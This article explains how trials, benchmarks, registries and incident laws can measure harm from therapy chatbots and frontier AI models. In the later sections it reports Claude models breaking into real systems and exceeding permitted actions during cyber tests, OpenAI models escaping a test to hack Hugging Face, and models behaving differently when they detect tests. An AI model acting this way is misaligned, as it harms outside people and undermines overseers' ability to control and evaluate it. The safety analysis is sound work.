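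The people who are most ill can't reach that threshold, however much worse they get. The PHQ-9 only goes up to 27, so a score that starts at 21 or higher can't rise by seven points. The index would also miss Nina, whose total score improved. Researchers would find her only by checking the question about suicidal thoughts separately in week two.

The share of people who get worse can show harm that the average conceals. Imagine a trial with 100 people in each group:

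| | Chatbot | Control |
|---|---|---|
| People who improve | 80, by 5 points each | 95, by 2 points each |
| People who get worse | 20, by 8 points each | 5, by 8 points each |
| Average improvement | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |

The chatbot group does better on average, yet 15 more people in it get reliably worse.

A trial shows only the chatbot's net effect on how many people get worse. If 10% of people get worse in each group, the chatbot may have no effect on worsening, or it may harm some people while protecting an equal number of others.

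Some trials of mental health apps already publish these shares. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* used a different cutoff, the smallest change that matters clinically. After eight weeks, PHQ-9 scores had worsened by more than that in 7.9% of the app group and 13% of the control group, which suggests that the app protected some people. But the shares were nearly equal in the trial's adverse event data from a follow-up assessment, at 9% and 10.1%. Those data covered only 40% of the app group and 59% of the control group, so the comparison depends heavily on how the missing participants fared.

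The number of people who get worse is often too small to support a firm conclusion. In *USleep*, five people in one of the audio groups got reliably worse, compared with one in the control group. That difference could easily be chance, but it is a reason to study that program closely in a larger trial.

*Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Web-Based and Mobile Interventions* cites estimates that 5% to 10% of people get worse after in-person therapy. Comparing a chatbot trial's results with these estimates can't replace a control group, because a chatbot could double mildly stressed workers' chance of getting worse and the rate could still be below 10%.

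### Harms with no box on the form

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 articles and identified 22 types of possible harm. Some, such as worsening suicidal thoughts, can be recorded on an ordinary adverse event form. Others aren't medical events and may never show up in a symptom score. The table pairs several of these with checks a trial could add.

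| Possible harm | Why ordinary forms miss it | A check to add |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on the bot | Users may value the habit | Ask how they feel when they can't use it, and how often they see friends |
| Overestimating the bot's ability to treat them | A mistaken belief isn't a symptom | Ask what they rely on it for, and whether they have put off other care |
| Damage to the relationship with a therapist | No single event marks it | Ask about disagreements between the bot's advice and the therapist's |
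| Coming to see oneself mainly as a patient | Symptoms may stay the same | Ask how they describe themselves, before and after |
| Sudden loss of the bot | It may happen after the trial ends | Measure again once access has stopped |

Little is known about how common these harms are. The 22 types come from 32 conceptual articles, and Diel and colleagues counted the articles that mentioned each type, not the people harmed. For example, only one article mentioned the damage to therapy. Diel and colleagues also didn't assess the quality of the studies they included.

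Evidence about dependence is more plentiful but hard to interpret. In one survey that followed 3,843 adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. So a trial that found many dependent users might have recruited people who were already prone to dependence. In a randomized trial with 981 participants, the experimental conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes. As with Rosie's most active users, their problems may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

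The last row of the table describes something that has already happened. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Many trials also withdraw the product at the end, so a team that takes its final measurements on the last day of access would miss any such reaction.

### What the CONSORT Harms checklist requires

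CONSORT is a checklist of what researchers should include when they publish a randomized trial. Junqueira and colleagues' version for harms changes 13 of its items and adds three. Researchers publishing Nina's trial would have to:

- define the harms they planned to measure, and explain how and when they measured them
- describe how they found harms they hadn't planned for
- state whether the people assessing harm knew which group each participant was in
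- give results for each group, with the uncertainty, as they would for benefits
- state explicitly if they observed no harms
- explain why they left out any outcome, and where readers can find the data.

If the researchers had judged whether adverse events were related to the treatment, they would also have had to explain who made those judgments and how. Junqueira and colleagues are wary of such judgments because they can be biased when the assessors know who received the treatment. They also advise against calling a treatment "safe," because readers may think it causes no harm. Limbic's website used the word when it described its app as being as safe as a workbook.

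A checklist may not change reporting much by itself. In reviews covering 522 trials, the share that reported each item on the 2004 version ranged from 9% to 69%, and reporting improved only slightly after that version came out. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since updated the main checklist, which more journals endorse.

CONSORT Harms also covers only what researchers publish, not how thoroughly they look for harm. A team that only waited for emails could comply by saying so. All three versions of Nina's trial could also comply. One of them reported no adverse events, but its readers would at least learn that the researchers had counted only problems with the device.

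## How rare a harm can a trial rule out?

Even if researchers ask every participant about harm and publish all the answers, they may find no cases. How strongly this suggests that harm is rare depends largely on how many people they asked.

Suppose a chatbot harms a share *p* of its users. The chance that one user escapes harm is 1 − p, and if users' outcomes are independent, the chance that all *n* of them escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. In a small trial this chance can be high even for a fairly common harm. If a chatbot harmed one user in 100, a trial with 81 users would still see no cases 44% of the time. Researchers therefore look for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

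*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works well for groups of more than 30.

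If none of Therabot's 106 users suffered a particular harm, the true rate among people like them could still be as high as 2.8%. The Woebot team recorded no serious adverse events among the 81 users of its generative version, which gives a limit of 3.7%, or one user in 27. The real rate may be far lower. Both limits are 3 divided by the number of users, which gives the conventional 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other levels of confidence. For 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6, and Woebot's limit rises to 5.7%.

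The rule assumes that researchers notice every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked and how long they followed people. If a team detects only half of all cases, the limit doubles. Follow-up time matters too: 81 people using Woebot for two weeks add up to about three years of use. If the risk is steady, seeing no events in that time rules out only harms that the average user would experience about once a year or more.

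### Many replies from few users

Campellone and colleagues also found no broken guardrails in 2,207 generated replies. If the replies were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.14%, or one reply in 740. They probably weren't, because one person tends to raise the same subjects and write in the same style. Three of the four odd replies the team noticed went to one user in one session.

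Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which shows how many times too large the apparent sample is:

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of replies per user, and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same user. ρ is 0 if those replies fail independently of each other, and 1 if they all pass or fail together. Woebot's users received about 27 generated replies each. If we assume ρ is 0.1, the design effect is about 3.6, so the 2,207 replies carry as much information as about 610 independent ones, and the limit rises to 0.5%.

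The correlation of 0.1 between failures is a guess. Researchers can't estimate it from a trial with no failures, so it makes sense to try several values.

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of replies | Upper limit on failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,207 | 0.14% |
| 0.05 | about 950 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | about 610 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | about 250 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 81 | 3.7% |

In the last row, reading a second reply to the same user adds nothing. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same extreme for patients who share a medical practice. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number for 81 users could never exceed 810, however long their conversations were.

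Kaur (2026) cautions in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that putting an effective number into such formulas is only an approximation. A more exact method, the beta-binomial model, gives each user a separate failure rate. Under this model, with the same correlation of 0.1, Woebot's limit is about 0.3%, still twice the figure for independent replies.

### When some harm would happen anyway

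The rule of three applies only when nobody in the trial comes to harm. In a large trial of people with depression, some will attempt suicide with or without a chatbot, so researchers have to test whether the chatbot group has more attempts than the control group.

*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* addresses this problem for an inhaled painkiller. The researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients, enough to put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if they saw none. But they expected about 16 cases anyway, so they added a comparison group of similar size and planned another of 10,000 patients from a different period.

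The usual formula for comparing two rates is

*people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

The rate of harm is p₁ without the chatbot and p₂ with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which is called its power. The expression in square brackets measures how much the counts would vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference between the rates, so small differences require very large trials.

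Telling a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 would take 7.85 × 0.003 ÷ 0.000001, or about 23,500 people per group. The whole trial would need 47,000 people, more than 200 times as many as Therabot's, and its result would still depend on about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1 to 1.5 in 1,000, would take about 78,000 people per group. If a harm already affected 1% of people, a trial of Therabot's size could reliably detect an increase only if the bot raised the rate to nearly 10%.

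### The people a trial leaves out

These calculations apply only to people like those who took part. The Woebot trial excluded people with suicidal plans or a recent suicide attempt. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the researchers looked for harm among people who were less likely to experience it.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's public users would have been excluded from its trial. In a month, the chatbot seriously harms 1 in 100 of these people and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it harms 20 of the 2,000 who would have been excluded and about 10 of the other 98,000. The trial would show a rate of about 1 in 10,000, although the real rate is three times as high. Recruiting more people under the same rules would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. The trial can't rule out any rate of harm for the excluded group, because it included none of them.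 With n = 0, the probability of seeing no harm is (1 − p)⁰ = 1, whatever the rate p is.

The limit on failed replies is even narrower, because it covers only replies to messages that Woebot's harm classifier didn't flag. Campellone and colleagues trained that classifier to detect clear intent to harm oneself or others, or recent action to do so. Messages hinting at suicidal thoughts could still have reached the model, but the trial had excluded many of the people most likely to write them.

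### What benchmarks add

A benchmark can test the rare situation directly. If 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated, researchers would need to follow about 670,000 randomly chosen users for a week to find 1,000 such people. At VERA-MH's rates, simulating 1,000 conversations would cost about $1,100. If the chatbot never failed badly in those conversations, and they were independent, the upper limit on its rate of bad failures would be 0.3% of conversations of this kind.

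The benchmark has to be built for the purpose, though. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that only 0.39% of queries in the health benchmarks it covers involved suicidal thoughts and 0.19% involved self-harm.

Simulated conversations also come in clusters. If 100 personas have ten conversations each, and the correlation within each persona is 0.1, the 1,000 conversations are equivalent to about 530 independent ones. In the Oxford trial, ten runs of a simulated patient nearly always gave the same result, which suggests a correlation much closer to 1. The effective number would then be nearer 100 and the limit nearer 3%. Repeating a conversation is still useful because a model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling (2026)*, the estimated failure rate of a small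 Gemma model started near zero and rose as the researchers repeated the prompts. A tester therefore needs many different personas and several runs of each.

Kaur shows that a clean benchmark is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without a failure, while a model that fails on 0.1% has a 59% chance. Kaur also points out that a clean result sets no limit on failures in real use unless the test resembles that use, because all the failures could occur in situations that users often bring but the test hardly includes.

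Reviewing real conversations solves that problem but again yields few cases. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with the therapy app Ash. Six contained suicidal or self-harm content, and Ash offered crisis resources in all six. Using the rule of three, the researchers estimated that missed cases made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

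That limit applies to all conversations, but only about 1% of them called for crisis resources. An app that missed half of those would also fail in 0.5% of all conversations. Only the six conversations that called for crisis resources can be used to estimate how often Ash fails people who need help, and solving (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05 gives a limit of 39%.

The team learned more by searching for cases. A language model screened 20,000 conversations, and clinicians read those it flagged that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They found three conversations about self-harm in which Ash had offered no crisis resources. If 1% of the 20,000 involved suicide or self-harm, and the screening missed no failures, Ash failed in three of about 200, or 1.5%. The users had all agreed to share their data and may differ from those who hadn't. Ash gave one of the three people a crisis line two sessions later.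 Another received crisis resources three days later, and said in feedback that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation. But the review covered only what people wrote in the app, so it couldn't show whether any of the three later came to harm.

### One estimate from three uncertain numbers

The risk formula introduced earlier combines these kinds of evidence. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 10 million monthly users, and the harm is a suicide attempt caused by a bad reply.

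| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in a risky situation | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Those who then get a bad reply | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| Those who then attempt suicide because of it | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

With the middle values, 20,000 users are in a risky situation, 400 of them get a bad reply, and four attempt suicide because of it.

Multiplying the three high values gives 240 attempts a month, and multiplying the three low values gives fewer than one a year. That range is too wide, because the three guesses are unlikely to all be so far off in the same direction. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% upper limits in further calculations to be cautious can backfire. They recommend carrying the whole range of uncertainty through the calculation.

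The high values are about 2, 3 and 10 times the middle ones. If each range is a 95% interval and the errors are independent, the combined factor *F* follows from

*(log F)² = (log 2)² + (log 3)² + (log 10)²*

This gives an F of about 14, so the range runs from about 0.3 to 56 attempts a month. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on this logarithmic scale, the average is about 10, well above the middle estimate of four, because the high values are much further from it than the low ones.

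Most of the uncertainty comes from the last term. Even if the company knew the first two exactly, the range would still be 0.4 to 40. If it narrowed the last term from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3, the range would shrink to 0.7 to 22. Yet evidence about what follows a bad reply is scarce. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), Diel and colleagues found that it is unclear how often chatbots are sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear, and how this affects users.

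A trial couldn't measure so small an effect directly. Suppose one user in 10,000 would attempt suicide in a given month anyway, or 1,000 of the 10 million. By the formula for comparing rates, a trial would need about 10 billion people per group to detect four more, which is more people than there are on Earth. Enrolling only people in the risky situation would make the trial much smaller. If 1% of them would attempt suicide anyway, it would need about 4 million per group, which is still out of reach.

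### Pooled trials, registries and large simple trials

Pooling trials lowers the limit quickly at first. Limbic's researchers recorded no serious adverse events among the 322 people assigned to their app. Adding Woebot's 81 generative users lowers the limit to 0.7%, although the two trials lasted only six weeks and two weeks. The 38 depression trials in Sohn and colleagues' review had 7,401 participants. If half of them had used a chatbot, and researchers had looked for a harm in every trial and found none, the limit would be about 0.08%. But in most chatbot trials researchers haven't looked that carefully, and a pooled limit applies to the average across very different products.

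Trials without any cases also make it harder to pool results. *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice* proposes adding up to three imaginary cases, a limit taken from the rule of three, to each group in such trials and repeating the analysis for every combination. Readers shouldn't rely on a conclusion that a few imaginary cases would change.

A registry, which lists a product's users and records what happens to them, could cover far more people than a trial. Drug safety researchers compare the number of reported cases with the number they would expect from the background rate. To allow for unreported cases, they may repeat the calculation with up to ten times as many cases as were reported, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*. With a million users and a background rate of 1 suicide attempt per 10,000 people a month,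 researchers would expect 100 attempts a month. If they received 20 reports in a month, the true number could be from 20 to 200, so the chatbot might look protective or dangerous. Linking the registry to hospital records would reduce the number of missed cases. Researchers would still need a background rate from similar people, because those who seek out a therapy bot are probably less well than the general public.

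Large simple trials keep the random comparison and save money by collecting only a few outcomes. The British trial reported in *Multi-faceted intervention to improve management of antibiotics for children* needed 155 medical practices per group, with about 750 children in each practice. One of its aims was to check that hospital admissions didn't rise from 1 to 2 per 100 children. Because the researchers assigned whole practices, they had to allow for a correlation of 0.03 between children at the same practice. The 116,000 children in each group were therefore equivalent, by the design effect formula, to about 5,000 children assigned individually.

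A chatbot company can avoid most of that loss by randomizing users individually. A company with a few million users could find the 47,000 people needed to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000, though it would have to track how they fared outside the app. If 100 people per million attempted suicide each month without the chatbot, even a trial with a million people in each group could reliably detect only a rise to about 144 or more. The middle estimate for the invented chatbot was 0.4 extra attempts per million, about a hundredth of that rise.

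## Which trial methods could be used for frontier models?

The largest AI developers could run trials with a million people in each group, which no therapy company could do. For a two-group trial of that size, OpenAI would need 0.25% of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. The randomized studies of general assistants so far have been about a thousandth the size of such a trial. They also compared different ways of using a model, or using a model with not using one, but a developer about to release a model needs to compare it with the one it replaces.

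### Two trials of ChatGPT in everyday life

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned people to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked, which made nine groups of about 109. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

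In this trial, the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. The discussion in the paper's first version instead opened by reporting that participants were less lonely afterward, especially with the engaging voice, but that long daily use could reduce socializing. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, objected that participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Average use was also only 5.32 minutes a day, which seems too little to make anyone much lonelier.

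Their statistical complaint is weaker. Fang and colleagues predicted loneliness at week four from loneliness at the start and daily use, and Ophir and colleagues wanted them to predict the change in loneliness instead. But if

*final score = a + b × starting score + c × use,*

then subtracting the starting score from both sides gives

*change = a + (b − 1) × starting score + c × use.*

Both equations give the same estimate of the effect of use, *c*. Heavy and light users may differ in many ways besides their starting scores, and neither equation adjusts for those differences. Ophir and colleagues would also make the average fall in loneliness the main finding. But every group used ChatGPT, so the fall can't be compared with any change in people who didn't use it. The improvement in the Ash study has the same weakness, because that study had no control group.

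In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made their comparison by paying 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, 306 for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (interval roughly 0.01 to 0.19). The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the study, when participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The researchers found no significant effect on mood, general well-being or time spent working.

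About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. If that explains the result, ChatGPT could have left people a little lonelier even if it had answered every question perfectly, and grading its replies would not have revealed the effect.

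The result is fragile, though. The researchers chose a one-day control partly to keep dropout similar between the groups, but 26% of the control group missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Of the two-week participants who finished, 19% had broken the rules at least once. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who complied for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, while those who complied for one day earned less than $6. The researchers also replaced their preregistered analysis of the final survey with one that used every survey, although they report that the original approach gave similar estimates.

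### A hundred thousand users on each version

Suppose a company is about to replace the model behind its assistant. It invites users to join a study, and 200,000 agree. For three months, a random half get the new model and the rest keep the old one. With the participants' permission, the company uses their health records to count how many need emergency care for a mental health crisis. In the group with the old model, 0.10% do.

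| | Old model | New model, if equally safe | New model, at the smallest rise the trial would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected crises | 100 | 100 | 144 |
| Rate | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.144% |

By the usual formula for comparing two rates, this trial has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of roughly 0.04 percentage points. Among 800 million users, a rise of that size would mean about 350,000 extra crises in three months. If the rise were half as large, causing about 175,000 extra crises, the trial would miss it two times in three.

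Trials of common outcomes need far fewer people, particularly if researchers measure the outcome before the trial as well as after. In the MIT and OpenAI study, starting loneliness strongly predicted final loneliness (coefficient 0.877). If the correlation is about that high, adjusting for the starting score removes about 77% of the variation. A trial would then need about 360 people per group, instead of 1,570, to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations like the one Zhao and colleagues found. A company could run a trial of that size for almost every major update.

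The company also has to decide which model to give users outside the study in the meantime. Giving them all the new model at once would lose the protection of a staged release, but limiting it to the study group would make everyone else wait three months for any improvements, including those to safety. A company might reasonably wait a few weeks for the first results and then widen access in steps, while keeping the comparison group on the old model until the study ends.

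### Outcomes, stopping rules and the monitoring board

Before assigning anyone, the company would publish the harms it planned to compare. This is harder for a general assistant than for a therapy bot, because the assistant could do harm in more ways. If researchers test 20 separate harms at the usual 5% level, and the new model affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will look significant. They could make each test 20 times stricter, but the trial would then need nearly twice as many people. They would do better to name one or two main harms and treat an unexpected difference in any other, like the pregnancy complications in Rosie's trial, as something to check in the next trial.

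Checking the results repeatedly creates a similar problem. A company that checks five times and stops at the first result below the 5% threshold will stop a harmless model about 14% of the time. Trialists therefore agree on stopping rules in advance. Under one common rule, they stop early only if the difference is more than three standard errors. Halfway through the example, if the old group had 50 crises, the company would stop only if the new group had at least 85.

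That rule makes sense for a promising drug, since stopping too soon can exaggerate a benefit. When monitoring for harm, a company might prefer a threshold of two standard errors, which would stop the trial at 73 crises against 50. This would raise more false alarms but expose fewer people to a bad model. Statistics alone can't determine the right threshold, which is a good reason to set it before anyone has seen the counts.

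An independent monitoring board would then apply the rule, because employees with a launch date to meet have an incentive to attribute a difference such as 70 crises in one group and 50 in the other to chance. In medicine, such a board usually has outside clinicians and statisticians who see the results for each group while the researchers running the trial do not. An AI company's board would also need people who understand the model, and the company would have to promise to pause the rollout if the board asked.

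Full reporting matters most when the result is unclear. Suppose the trial ended with 100 crises on the old model and 125 on the new one. The confidence interval for the difference would run from about 4 fewer crises to 54 more, so the data would be compatible with a rise of more than half, yet the company could truthfully announce that it had found no significant difference. A registered plan would commit the company to publishing the counts and the interval, even if it had lost interest in the question.

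### A harm register with denominators

A harm register is a running list of every harm found in either group, with its date, its severity and the model version involved. To calculate rates of harm, the company also has to record how many people or conversations it searched. Some recent security incidents show how much the choice of denominator matters.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted actions and affected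 real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs.

| What was searched | Cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 cyber test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| 43 runs of the British test | 9 | about 1 in 5 |

The 1 in 120 million figure is accurate but nearly useless as a forecast, because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with breaking into systems. The British figure is a far better guide to what that model might do in a similar test, although it comes from only 43 runs with the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off. For a chatbot, harms can similarly be counted per user or per conversation in which a user was at risk, and a register should give both rates, as the Ash reviews illustrated.

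Anthropic's first scan also missed the fourth incident, which staff found only while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. Any register will miss some cases, but this matters less in a randomized trial if the company searches both groups equally hard, because the missed cases should then be spread evenly between them.

### Consent, switching and updates in mid-study

Online companies often test small changes on users without asking each of them, but participants should agree before a study tracks their psychiatric emergencies through health records. The people who agree will differ from those who don't. Someone who is hiding suicidal thoughts from their family may not want to share hospital records with an AI company, so the trial could underrepresent the users most important to include. Zhao and colleagues' study had a similar selection problem, because it admitted only people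 willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

A company could instead randomize the order in which all users get the new model, without asking for individual consent, and compare only the data it already collects in the app. This would include every user, but the company would learn nothing about hospital visits, and many people would object to an experiment on their mental health that they hadn't agreed to join.

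Participants can also switch to another product. If a fifth of the group given the new model switched to a rival as safe as the old one, the detectable rise of 0.044 points would shrink to about 0.035, and the company would need about 150,000 people in each group to have the same chance of finding it. Researchers should keep following people who switch and count them in their randomly assigned group, since some may have left because the new model upset them. They should also ask all participants which other assistants they use.

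Missing data can distort a trial's results as much as switching can. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, dropout was 12 percentage points higher in one group than in the other. In the example, that gap would be 12,000 people. If 0.47% of them had a crisis that went unrecorded, about 56 cases would be missing, more than the 44 that the trial was designed to detect. This is the main reason to use health records, which don't depend on participants answering a survey.

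A frontier developer is also likely to change one of the versions being tested during a three-month trial. Suppose the new model raises the crisis rate by 0.044 points, and the company unknowingly fixes the fault halfway through. There will then be about 22 extra crises instead of 44, and the difference usually won't be statistically significant. The company could freeze both versions, but it shouldn't leave a dangerous fault in place for the sake of the trial.

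If a model is updated during a trial, researchers can compare two release policies instead of two fixed versions. One group gets every update immediately, and the other gets each update three months later. The result doesn't describe any single model, but it shows whether getting updates early leaves people better or worse off, however many times the model changes. If the company also logs the date of each update, researchers can look for the one after which the groups began to diverge.

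### Where randomization stops helping

A therapy bot has a stated purpose, so its trial can measure whether people get less depressed. A general assistant writes code, explains contracts and talks to lonely people. Averaging results across all these uses could hide serious harm to the small share of users who rely on it for emotional support. Researchers could recruit those users separately, but they would need to do the same for every important use, and people invent new uses after release.

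Some of the people a model harms will not be in the trial. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Comparing the health of users on the old and new versions could not have detected that. If the new model wrote more convincing scams, they would harm both groups equally, along with the rest of the public, so the trial would show no difference between the groups.

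Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. A randomized release has an advantage over a benchmark here, because users bring their own problems and the model has no obvious sign that it is being compared with its predecessor. This advantage applies only to behavior common enough to occur during the trial. Anthropic's four incidents suggest that a model can also do real damage when it mistakes real use for a test. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation while its actions were affecting real systems.

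Counting cases in a trial doesn't work for catastrophes. If 100,000 people use a new model and none of them causes or suffers a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 users. Among 800 million users, that limit would allow 24,000 catastrophes. A larger trial could lower the limit, but a trial designed to count catastrophes is unacceptable at any size, because the aim is to prevent even the first one.

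### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers therefore support claims about catastrophes with an argument instead of a trial. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues from eight claims that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The claims include that Anthropic's models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, that severe and widespread misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the damage.

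Anthropic considers unknown misalignment "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence taken together: experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training the current models received, and an assessment of how those models behave. Based on any one of these alone, it considers such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely."

That step is sound only if the four lines of evidence are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. If a model recognized tests and behaved well in them, several of those lines might be wrong at once, much as replies to the same user can fail together. Anthropic says that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

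METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

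In a clinical trial, that last criticism would mean that the study was too small for its null result to provide much evidence. METR's reason for agreeing is also likely to stop applying. A model that is safe because it can't do much becomes less safe as it improves, and developers release improvements every few months.

An independent board would have to avoid the terms under which Jurkovic and colleagues did their review. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they say their conclusions didn't change during its checks. But examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than someone reading only the public report would have concluded.

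METR had much more access, including to other non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points to the likely difficulty that the company's best tests of this ability have saturated, meaning that the models score too close to the top for the tests to show further progress. An early warning threshold has the same purpose as a stopping rule, and it is useful only if tests can still measure progress near it.

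### What the incident reporting laws count

American states have begun to require frontier developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws set reporting deadlines similar to those for American drug trials, but they cover far fewer events.

| | Drug trials | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
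|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Study staff tell the sponsor, who tells the FDA | Frontier developers; members of the public may report too | Frontier developers |
| What counts | Staff record all adverse events; the FDA quickly gets serious, unexpected ones that the drug may have caused | "Critical safety incidents," such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | "Critical safety incidents," with some definitions matched to California's |
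| How fast | 15 days, or 7 if the event is fatal or life-threatening | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Denominator | The number of people in each group | None required | None required |

New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15-day deadline, but it can start later. New York's runs from when the company determines that an incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025), while California's runs from discovery (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A company that spent a month investigating before reaching a conclusion could meet New York's deadline and miss California's.

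The threshold for harm matters more than reporting speed. An analysis by the California Assembly describes the catastrophic risks in SB 53 as those causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A careful trial would record what happened to Nina, the invented participant whose suicidal thoughts worsened for a week, but neither state's records would include it. Even a million such cases wouldn't trigger a report unless one of the narrower definitions applied.

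*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that even the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law. State senator Scott Wiener first proposed a broader bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Wiener considers the law's narrower scope a mistake. Clinical trials record minor events partly because they can give warning of serious ones. A register should likewise include cases where an AI breaks out of a test and attacks a company, even if no one is killed.

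According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a California incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. The company doesn't have to state how many people used the model or how many conversations it searched. If one developer reports three incidents and another reports none, officials can't tell whether the second has a safer model, has fewer users or searched less thoroughly. Drug regulators face the same difficulty with reports about medicines already on sale, but they can usually compare those reports with a trial.

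Outsiders will learn even less, because the public can't obtain the reports through records requests and companies may redact trade secrets from the versions lawmakers see, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the state will publish anonymized annual summaries (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). If those summaries leave out model versions as well as company names, researchers can't use them to check whether an update made things worse.

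### Should trials be mandatory?

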